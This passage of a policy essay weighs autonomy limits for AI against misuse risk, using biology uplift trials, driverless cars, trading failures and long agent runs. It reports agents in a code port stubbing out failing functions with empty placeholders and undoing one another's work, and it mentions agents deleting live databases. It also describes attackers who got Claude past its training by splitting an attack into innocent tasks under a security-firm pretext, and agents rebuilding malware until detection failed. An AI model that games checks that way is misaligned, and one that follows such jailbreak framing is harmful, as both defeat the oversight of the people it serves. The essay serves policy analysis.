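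A rough calculation shows how much an effect of this size would change the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that 100 people a year made a serious attempt of this kind and that one in 10,000 would succeed without AI, an average of one success per century. Multiplying by 1.32 gives 1.3 per century, and the top of the interval gives about 2.4. Nobody knows the real inputs, and available help might also tempt more people to try. But modest uplift adds little risk when it goes to novices who nearly always fail, and would add much more if it went to people who already come close to succeeding.

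A November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, changes how the trial should be read. The researchers, from the think tank RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing biological attacks, went through the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task. The task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, a computer problem that requires no manual skill. Of the 56 people who requested the right pieces, many also requested others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people attempted a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them, or 41 percent, finished the task. The original analysis had measured those 12 successes against all 56 people, which implied a success rate of 21 percent and made poor bench skills look like the main obstacle.

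The wrong advice often came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The 41 percent probably overstates novices' manual skill, since those who chose correctly may also have been more able or careful. Even so, it is now harder to treat the trial as proof of a barrier that better models cannot lower.

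Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, the SecureBio scientists and their co-authors argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, so society should not rely on inexperience to keep it safe. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard. But over 90 percent of people in both groups failed the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory.

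GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* treats it as an open question whether a trial like this makes misuse look easier or harder than it is. The participants had only four hours a day, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help, restrictions that a determined attacker would not face. But they also received things an attacker would struggle to get, including a working laboratory, a stock of materials and freedom from suspicion, and they did not have to join the steps into one project. The article recommends starting now on trials of uplift for experts, who are already closer to success.

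The newest evidence suggests that chatbots' answers have kept improving faster than researchers have tested their practical effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, cites work in which current leading models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus, and concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Until such trials produce results, the evidence that a 2026 chatbot could take a novice all the way to a working biological weapon is indirect.

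Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases from 2026 in which Anthropic stopped work that could have helped someone develop biological weapons. The users were researchers, not novices, and the work could also have had legitimate purposes. These cases don't settle the matter, but they are a reason to pay more attention to trained users than the trials have so far.

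### When attackers use agents

Biology is the best case for the view that catastrophic misuse doesn't require an autonomous tool, because a person has to do the physical work. In hacking, the software can do nearly all of the work, and the evidence there is against that view.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025 and got into a small number of them. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state. The operators chose the targets and built software that let the agent work largely alone. They got around its training by splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling it that it worked for a security firm. The agent looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence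 value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

Those decisions would have met an autonomy rule's requirements for human checkpoints, but the attackers were the ones making them. A certificate confirming that an agent consults its user at consequential moments would have been accurate but would not have prevented the attack. A cap on the number of actions might have done more. At its peak the system made several requests per second, so if each request counted as an action, a limit of 200 would have stopped it within a couple of minutes. The attackers could have approved another 200 each time, but they would have needed someone at the keyboard throughout, and avoiding that labour was much of the system's appeal. In this case, a cap would have made the attack more laborious to scale even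 though the reviewers were malicious.

Within a year the method had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the method, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the hacking operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One criminal group stole login credentials for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group had agents test whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild the malware until they couldn't detect it.

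Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen the same trend. On November 24 it announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent software originally written for authorised security tests, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools gave them no new capability, but the attacks were faster, cheaper, more numerous and more persistent.

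So autonomy clearly makes misuse worse in hacking, where it replaces labour. These cases are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because no one is known to have died in them and they multiplied a familiar kind of crime. A large enough number of such attacks, or a single one on a hospital network or power grid, could meet California's definition, but that is an extrapolation. A cap would also be hard to enforce against attackers who run open models on their own computers, because they can remove any counter the developer installed.

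Autonomy is starting to matter in biology too. Running specialised design software used to require an expert. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that agents can increasingly run some of these design procedures themselves, so more people can use the software and experts can try far more designs. A person would still have to do most of the laboratory work, but researchers have built early systems in which AI plans and carries out physical experiments.

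Other cases lie between the chatbot and the autonomous hacker. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group already had the hardware and the expertise to use it, and its one known test flight seems to have failed. Its members directed the work closely and could have approved every step without losing much speed. Claude mainly contributed engineering skill, which an autonomy rule doesn't measure. Anthropic's filters, which screen requests by purpose, blocked many of the group's requests but not all.

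### Who puts misuse first

People who say that the real danger is human misuse mean different things. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026, and grouped them by the causal story behind them. On existential risk, eight guests argued that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from the people who use them. All eight arguments supported optimistic conclusions. Only three guests made the pessimistic argument that AI could give malevolent people the means to cause a catastrophe, while twelve feared a misaligned superintelligence and seven feared that a government or company would use powerful AI to control everyone else.

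These guests, then, more often put misuse first as a reason to worry less about AI than as a reason to worry about biological weapons. At least one of the optimists dismissed both dangers, arguing that language models add nothing meaningful to what a bioweapon maker could already find and that the real obstacle is practical expertise. The counts don't show what experts in general believe, since one host chose the guests and several spoke outside their field, but they help separate two similar arguments. The first is that misuse is the danger *instead of* autonomous AI. It depends on a prediction that systems will remain under control, which the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face made harder to defend. The second is that misuse is a danger *as well as* autonomous AI. This second argument is enough to object to a law that sorts systems by autonomy first, and someone who is very worried about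 loss of control can accept it.

Koçak and colleagues also found that the two sides disagree mostly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about present facts. Disputed facts made up 19 percent of the basic disagreements on existential risk, although factual statements were nearly 39 percent of the premises. The dispute over the uplift trials is also about a forecast. Nearly everyone accepts that novices using mid-2025 models mostly failed in the laboratory, but they disagree about whether novices using 2027 models will mostly fail too.

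### How defenders of autonomy rules can reply

Osogami could answer that an autonomy limit is meant to prevent loss of control, not terrorism, and that a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't address every risk. This is a fair defence of the limit, but it concedes that the limit addresses only one route to catastrophe. A legislature therefore can't use autonomy to decide which systems deserve attention first. If it did, it would examine the calculator agent and pass over the capable chatbot and the protein-design program.

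Defenders can also point out that other rules are better suited to misuse. Companies can screen DNA orders, developers can filter requests and investigate suspicious accounts, and California's law already lists help with weapons of mass destruction separately. These measures depend on what help is requested or who is asking for it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, suggests monitoring the tools that people connect to agents. A sudden rise in downloads of a password-guessing tool, for example, could be an early sign of new criminal uses. This reply is largely correct, but the alternatives also have gaps. The redesigned proteins got through DNA screening, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had little trouble with safeguards, and no company can filter requests to a model that an attacker has downloaded. Lawmakers who relied on these measures to address misuse would need to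 invest as much in them as in the autonomy rule.

One reply is that a tool that only advises has to work through a person, who may be clumsy, frightened, short of equipment or unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Hong and colleagues' trial is the best evidence for this, and it supports the view that a system that can act by itself is more dangerous than an equally capable one that can't. These human limits are a strong protection against novices, but a weaker one against trained biologists, and they offer almost none in hacking, where the work happens on a computer anyway. Some of the protection also came from mistakes that models no longer make. Automation would remove the rest, because the user's lack of skill would no longer matter if an agent could order materials and run a laboratory's machines by itself. Requiring approval from someone other than the user, such as the laboratory's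 staff, would then be a real safeguard against misuse.

The strong claim, that autonomy matters more than anything else about a system, does not hold for catastrophe in general. In the biological cases, autonomy stays close to zero while the danger varies with other things. The models that gave wrong advice in the 2025 trial and the newer ones that give correct advice differ in capability but are equally passive. Measures of autonomy also don't capture the difference between a novice and a trained virologist using the same model. No one has shown that a chatbot can lead a novice to mass murder, and the laboratory evidence so far is against it for the models of 2025 and unsettled for those of 2026.

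The comparison strengthens the weak claim. In hacking, autonomy determines how many victims a small group can attack at once, and a regulator who knew only what a model could explain would miss this. The same may soon be true of biological design. A sensible rule for these cases would consider both how autonomous an agent is and what it can access, since an unattended agent is more dangerous to the public with hacking tools or a laboratory robot than with a spreadsheet.

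## Autonomous systems with narrow tasks

Many machines act without supervision and endanger almost nobody. AlphaGo chooses all its own moves in a game of Go, and the worst possible result is a lost game. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. It does this without anyone's approval, because the patient may already be unconscious. An unnecessary shock can hurt the patient, but the device cannot hurt anyone else.

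A system can cause only what its available actions, alone or in combination, make possible. A defibrillator that operates unsupervised for ten years has more chances to deliver a faulty shock, but it can't do any new kind of harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned. This standard is stricter than ordinary medical practice, which accepts a device that acts on a human heart without supervision because the possible harm is small compared with the benefit.

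A small action space protects against harm only while the system is confined to it. OpenAI's test agents started with a small action space, as AlphaGo did, but they had the skill to enlarge it. AlphaGo has no ability that would help it act outside the game, so its safety comes from its narrow skills as well as its narrow access.

### Driverless cars

Driving is the best case for measuring how autonomy relates to harm, because cars cover enormous distances and police records provide a human baseline. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation:

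| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Helps with steering or speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Watches the road and stays ready to take over at any time |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Nothing, while those conditions last |
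| 5 | Drives itself in all conditions | Nothing |

Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate its cars above Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools on both autonomy and efficacy, because a car acts directly on the physical world and nobody can undo a collision. A regulator who went by autonomy would restrict Waymo's taxis before the general-purpose Claude agent.

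*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. It covers 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025, and compares them with human crash rates in the Phoenix area, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, matched by location, time of day and day of the week. Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury (95 percent confidence interval 77 to 88), 86 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed (80 to 93), and 90 percent fewer with a serious or fatal injury (78 to 100). Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) puts the reduction at 359 injury crashes.

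The share of driving done overnight, when human crash rates are highest, is four times as large for Waymo as for people. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that people who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population of drivers. Without adjusting for place and time, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be roughly 70 to 75 percent lower than that of human drivers (0.18 × 1.71 is about 0.31, and 0.18 × 1.41 is about 0.25).

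The benefit varies by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, and no type of crash was significantly more common. In Waymo's own newer figures, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, the cars had 15 such intersection crashes where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a much smaller reduction.

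*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind a reasonable person would report to the police. The difference was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, though on a small sample. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but they were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. One likely reason is that a careful car cannot stop other people from driving into it. The study, done for IIHS, is independent of Waymo, although it relies on the company for mileage.

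Companies other than Waymo do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studies the mix of crash types rather than crash frequency, so it can include every company that files federal reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, while human drivers were as likely to strike as to be struck. The pattern holds when Waymo is excluded, but the estimate is then very imprecise.

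Jang also notes that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger, which left fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Comparisons based on injuries may therefore exaggerate how well driverless cars drive. The airbag results are less open to this objection, as are Teoh and colleagues' results, which include crashes without injuries.

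Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate. They provide little evidence about rare disasters. Waymo accepts that fatal crashes are still too infrequent for a direct comparison, and a safe record over many separate trips would not reveal the risk of a faulty software update that affected every car at once.

### Partly automated cars

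Level 2 systems are less autonomous than Waymo's and have a person supervising them throughout, but the evidence that they improve safety is much weaker. IIHS (2024) reviewed crash records and insurance data, including studies of BMW and Nissan cars, and found little sign that these systems prevent crashes. Its president said they were a convenience, like power windows, rather than a safety feature.

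People supervise badly when a machine does most of the work. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a monthlong study in which drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's system than when driving unassisted. Some became more distracted as they got used to it. Many Tesla drivers soon learned the timing of the car's attention reminders. They adapted to the safeguard, much like users who approve an agent's commands by habit.

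The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated two fatal crashes involving such systems. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes how Ford cars using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably distracted by a cell phone and was going about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone. NTSB also blamed Ford for a system that permitted such speeds. Two crashes are too few to establish a crash rate. AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) also cautions that earlier research on distraction mostly involved the first versions of these systems.

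More autonomy does not necessarily mean more risk. A driving system that works well enough for its driver to stop paying attention, but still needs the driver to intervene, can be more dangerous than a more autonomous one. A cap on autonomy that forced Waymo to use less capable cars with inattentive supervisors would probably cause more crashes than it prevented.

The comparison does not prove that autonomy itself makes cars safer. Waymo's taxis have expensive sensors, drive only in areas the company has chosen and are professionally maintained, while people use Level 2 cars mostly on highways. Waymo also removed the human driver only after long testing, so its cars may be highly autonomous partly because they were already safe. This resembles Osogami's rule, which would let agents act alone for longer only as evidence accumulates. The driving record is therefore evidence against a fixed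 ceiling on autonomy, but not against requiring developers to provide evidence before each increase.

### A law that requires autonomous action

In one case, US law requires a machine to act without human approval. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in all new cars and light trucks. According to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*, the system must warn the driver and then brake by itself, at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. The original deadline was 2029, but NHTSA is seeking to extend it to 2031.

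IIHS found that warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27 percent, while warnings combined with automatic braking reduced them by half. Autonomy helps here because a driver who has to approve the braking often reacts too late.

Defenders of autonomy limits can accept this example. The brakes act briefly, in one kind of emergency, and the driver then continues driving. SAE puts such systems at Level 0 because they don't drive the car for any sustained period. Osogami's cap would also allow them, because it limits long sequences of actions rather than single ones. But the example does refute the presumption that the law should always prefer a human decision to an automatic one.

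### When a narrow system is dangerous

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, started using new software to route its customers' orders. A technician had failed to copy the software to one of eight servers, and orders sent to that server set off an old function that the firm no longer used. The function kept buying and selling because it did not detect when a customer's order was complete. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that worked. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost about $440 million.

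Knight's program could do almost nothing except trade shares, and it had no goal of its own. It was dangerous because it had access to the firm's money and made about 1,500 trades a second, most of which Knight could not undo. This was a disaster for one company and its investors, but it fell well short of California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

A limit on the money at risk would have worked much better than a cap on the number of actions, since a properly working trading system also sends huge numbers of orders. US rules already required brokers to have controls of this kind, which limit what a program can lose but still let it act alone. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate controls.

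The most extreme narrow system would be a computer that launched a country's nuclear missiles whenever its sensors reported an attack. It would be less general than AlphaGo, and limiting the length of its action sequences would not help, because its first action would be the catastrophe. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this to be a false alarm, but a fully automatic system would have had nobody to make that judgement.

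Osogami's proposal rules out such a machine through its list of permitted actions, not its limit on the number of actions. Osogami notes that the United States and China have agreed that AI systems should not control nuclear weapons. That agreement concerns what a single decision can do, so it would also apply to a system that acted once in fifty years.

Autonomous weapons fall between these cases. Some existing weapons circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar, then attack it without a further human decision. Each can destroy one radar, but thousands of cheap weapons that selected people as targets could kill on a vast scale, even if each were no more general or autonomous than the radar-hunting kind. A mistaken attack could also start or widen a war, and the damage would then depend on how governments responded.

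Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block them, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The group's drafts would have governments limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an attack. Only the limit on duration is close to a limit on autonomy, since the others restrict what the weapon can reach and how much damage it can do.

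### Which tools widen an agent's reach

An AI agent's reach is harder to determine than a weapon's, because users can give it new tools at any time. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, examined 177,436 publicly available tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. They all use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Stein collected them from the code-sharing site GitHub and a specialised registry, then used a language model to sort them by what they do. People who checked samples agreed with the model's labels for 81 percent of tools on whether a tool observes, reasons or acts, and for 72 percent on whether it works in a restricted or an open-ended environment.

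Stein argues that five changes in these tools widen what agents can do and amplify the risks:

1. Tools act on the world instead of only observing it.
2. They work in open-ended environments, such as a web browser, instead of through a restricted connection to one service.
3. They serve higher-stakes tasks.
4. People use them across more kinds of work and more countries.
5. AI systems help to write them, so the supply no longer depends on human effort.

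Tools that act, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over 16 months. Open-ended tools rose from 41 to 50 percent, and 94 percent of those open-ended downloads were of tools that could act. The share of new tool packages that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026.

High-stakes tools were less common. Stein estimated stakes from a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's finances or reputation. Most tools that take actions served occupations in the middle of this scale, such as computer administration. Finance was the main exception. The number of packages that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein warns that many agents withdrawing money at once could cause something like a bank run, but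 describes such effects as mostly theoretical so far.

The study had download figures for only about a fifth of the tool packages, and a download does not prove that an agent used the tool. It does not cover private tools. Stein also did not measure harm, so the five changes are based on reasoning about what increases risk, not on statistical evidence. Part of that reasoning is supported by real accidents in which agents deleted live databases because they had tools that could take irreversible actions.

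Stein treats an agent's autonomy as depending on how people configure it, not on which tools it has. A regulator would need to track both autonomy and tools, because a change in either can make the other more dangerous.

Narrow tools are easier to judge than general ones, though not necessarily safer. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency may be dangerous, but its purpose is clear. A browser can download a necessary file or malware, and no one can tell from its description which it will download.

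### Setting limits for each type of agent

A different property mainly determines how bad the outcome could be in each of these cases:

| System | Range of tasks | What mainly determines the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | One game | Access: it can affect nothing outside the game |
| Implanted defibrillator | One treatment | Access: it can reach one patient's heart |
| Driverless taxi | Driving | Stakes: it can kill people nearby, and a shared fault could affect many cars |
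| Automatic emergency braking | One manoeuvre | Reversibility: the driver regains control within moments |
| Knight's trading program | Buying and selling shares | Access to the firm's money, and trades it could not undo |
| Automatic nuclear retaliation | One decision | Stakes and irreversibility of a single action |
| Autonomous weapon | Finding and attacking targets | Stakes, multiplied by the number of weapons |
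| General-purpose AI agent | Very wide | Generality: nobody can list in advance what it might affect |

Generality is the main source of risk only in the last case. It makes a system's access, stakes and reversibility hard to predict, whereas the designer of a defibrillator can work them out in advance. Narrowness is therefore reassuring only if the few things a system can do are tolerable.

Osogami can reply that the proposal never required one limit for all systems, since each type of agent would have its own action space and autonomy limit. This answers the most obvious objection, that a limit of 200 actions would stop a driverless car within a block or two because the car adjusts its steering and speed many times a second. With separate limits, a regulator could let the car finish its journey, let the defibrillator work for years, and forbid automatic nuclear launch.

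Regulators can account for narrow autonomous systems by setting different autonomy limits for different systems, but autonomy then plays a smaller role in regulation. Before allowing a defibrillator unlimited autonomous actions and a missile system none, a regulator must judge what each system can access, what is at stake and whether its actions can be reversed. The autonomy limit follows from that judgement. Proposals that score several properties together make this explicit.

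Separate limits also work best for systems that already have their own regulators. Reed and colleagues observe that regulation of self-driving vehicles and similar machines tends to rely on testing and certification for a specific activity. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, in effect provides for a driving test for the vehicle. An agent built on a language model has no fixed activity. It may sort a spreadsheet and pay invoices on the same day, and installing one new tool can move it from one category to another. A regulator could classify each agent by the most dangerous tool it can reach, but any agent with an unrestricted browser would then fall into one of the strictest categories, even if it only looks up train times.

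## The benefits an autonomy limit would give up

A strict limit on an agent that looks up train times would sacrifice almost no benefit, because the agent takes few actions and someone can approve them all. The same limit on agents that work for days on a task would sacrifice much more, because much of their value comes from not having to wait for people. They can work through the night, and one person can keep dozens of them busy at once. Requiring them to stop for approval gives up part of that value, and how much depends on how often they stop.

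### The cost of stopping for review

Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions to finish a job, and each review takes a person five minutes. A review every 50 actions means 100 reviews, or more than eight hours of human time. A review every 500 actions means ten reviews, or 50 minutes. Raising the limit on actions between reviews from 50 to 500 saves seven and a half hours, while raising it to 5,000 saves only another 45 minutes. On these numbers, most of the labour saving comes from moderately long runs.

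The calculation assumes that a review takes five minutes no matter how many actions the agent has taken. That gives the reviewer six seconds per action after 50 actions, but just over half a second after 500. A reviewer who spent six seconds on every action would need more than eight hours for the whole job, whatever the limit. Less frequent reviews save human time only if the reviewer looks less closely at each action or can judge the work in some other way, such as by running tests on it.

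Waiting for a reviewer can delay an agent more than the review itself does. Amplifying, which publishes statistics on coding agents, sampled 120 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that GitHub's Copilot agent made and developers accepted in August 2026. The median time to acceptance was 1.24 hours with human review and 0.2 hours without it. If each of 100 reviews delayed the agent by an hour, the job would take about four days longer. The comparison is only a rough guide, since people probably review the larger and riskier changes, and a reviewer on call would respond faster. But it suggests that hiring on-call reviewers could reduce the delays caused by a limit without loosening it.

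### Three long runs from 2026

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the port covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

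Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and tried the method on three files. After that he mostly watched the agents and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the first full run, agents began undoing one another's work, so he had Claude forbid the commands responsible. Later, when functions would not compile, some agents replaced them with empty placeholders, so he changed the instructions again. Other copies of Claude reviewed the changes, and Sumner accepted the port once it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. The port introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed, and the new version corrects 128 bugs in the old one.

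The agents saved their work in 6,502 separate sets of changes. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 13 working weeks to review them all. In the busiest hour the agents saved 695 sets, enough to occupy 58 reviewers. A five-minute review after every 50 sets would have taken only about 11 hours. A limit would have slowed the port by days to months, depending on how often it required review, and even reviewing every set would have been faster than doing the port by hand. But Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the port, because it would have had to stop improving Bun in the meantime. Three months might also have been too long, so a strict limit could have kept the team from attempting the port.

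People played a larger part in GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent. Agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026), the engineer in charge, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, puts the resources used at about $120,000 in model use plus three weeks of Toub's time, compared with Toub's estimate of a year or two for a whole team.

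The new code arrived in 128 pull requests, and GitHub released 135 versions of the software during the migration. Other engineers helped review the code and connect the old and new parts (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*), but no human read all of the new code (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). The average pull request contained over 6,000 lines.

A law requiring a person to approve each pull request would have changed little here, because the project already had such checkpoints. A required stop every 50 actions would have been a much heavier burden. GitHub took about nine times as long as Bun, but it replaced its software piece by piece while the rest of the team kept adding features, so the difference does not show how much time review adds.

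The third case is a mathematical proof. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, implies that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its research system on the conjecture with a non-public Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of the run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it, and the system later improved the result twice.

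David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the work at PSI. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Halverson did an additional check of the proof and that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined its Lean version. Outside experts have since worked through the proof and understood it.

Human checkpoints during the run would have added little to the proof's reliability, since Lean rejects any invalid step. They would also have delayed it very little. If the system could have run only during a reviewer's eight-hour day, three full days of computing would have taken nine working days, which is trivial after 18 years. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years. If so, even a complete ban on such systems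 would only have delayed the proof.

An autonomy limit could cause some benefits to be lost rather than delayed, for two reasons. First, the limit also applies to runs that fail. If one run in 100 solves its problem, and each run requires 100 five-minute reviews, every success requires more than 830 hours of reviewing. A company might spend that time on a famous conjecture but not on an obscure one. Second, Osogami's condition that every permitted action must be harmless on its own could have ruled out both software projects, because their agents ran code that they had just written.

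### What long runs are worth

As a rough estimate, the Bun port saved about $735,000, assuming three engineers cost $900,000 a year ($300,000 each, including overheads). At that rate, it would take about 136,000 such ports a year to save $100 billion.

The saving probably overstates the benefit. Sumner's team was unwilling to do the port by hand, which suggests that they valued it less than the work it would have taken and the other improvements they would have forgone for a year. Published successes are also a poor sample of what agents achieve. Anthropic owns Bun and makes the model that ported it, and GitHub sells the agent that rewrote its software. Willison called the Bun port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", so most teams could not easily copy it. Chacon, who used agents to rewrite the version-control program Git, had expected them to finish in a few days if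 he left them running in loops, but he wrote that "it does not work that way".

Software rewrites also suit agents unusually well. Engineer's Codex explains that agents can check their work against the old program, which acts as a specification, although they tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. A new product has no such reference, and its designers often discover what they want by trial and error. Most of the value of long unsupervised runs therefore probably comes from work that a computer can check.

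An automatic check can show that a result is correct without showing that the agent behaved acceptably while producing it, so the check doesn't by itself justify a legal exemption for this kind of work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also working on automatically graded tasks.

Wages are a poor measure of the value of scientific results, which can be worth far more than the hours they save. A new treatment benefits every patient who takes it, and the Aaronson-Ambainis proof has no market price. An autonomy limit could therefore give up much larger benefits than an estimate based on software would indicate.

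### How much of the value needs autonomy

Critics of bans emphasise these scientific gains. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, replied that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and research, raise productivity and lower families' costs (ITIF 2026). ITIF (2025) had earlier argued that a ban would "halt scientific progress" and recommended monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems instead.

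These are objections to banning more capable AI, and they apply to an autonomy limit only where the gains depend on unsupervised action. If a model suggests a promising drug, clinical trials still take years, so an extra day of review at the start hardly matters. The objection is stronger for an automated laboratory that chooses each experiment based on the results of the last, because the equipment sits idle during every pause for approval. ITIF's 2025 statement, made seven months before the intrusion at Hugging Face, also described current systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats".

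Supporters of a ban reply that most of the benefits do not require superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. It argues that AI tools could still help people flourish and solve pressing problems. Bengio's Scientist AI, which would answer questions without pursuing goals, is one design for keeping scientific benefits while removing most of the agency.

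The three cases partly support this view. A system that only answers questions is well suited to producing proofs, because Lean can check them. GitHub completed its rewrite with people reviewing the work throughout. Bun is the hardest case for this view, because at one stage the new code had about 16,000 compiler errors. If Claude had only suggested corrections and a person had needed one minute to apply each, that stage alone would have taken 267 hours. A simple program could have applied the corrections automatically, but Claude and that program together would again have been an agent.

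Osogami says of the slower growth in autonomy under a limit, "This is our intention." Slower growth would give up some benefits, because longer sequences of actions let an agent achieve more, and he notes that usefulness and risk often increase together. People have usually been able to correct their mistakes because they act slowly and on a small scale, but agents can act too fast and too widely for that. He also hopes that regulation will speed up research on making agents easier to control, which would let people recover some of the lost benefits later.

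### When a limit is worth its cost

A simple cost-benefit rule makes the trade-off explicit. A limit is worth having if

Δ*p* × *L* > *B*

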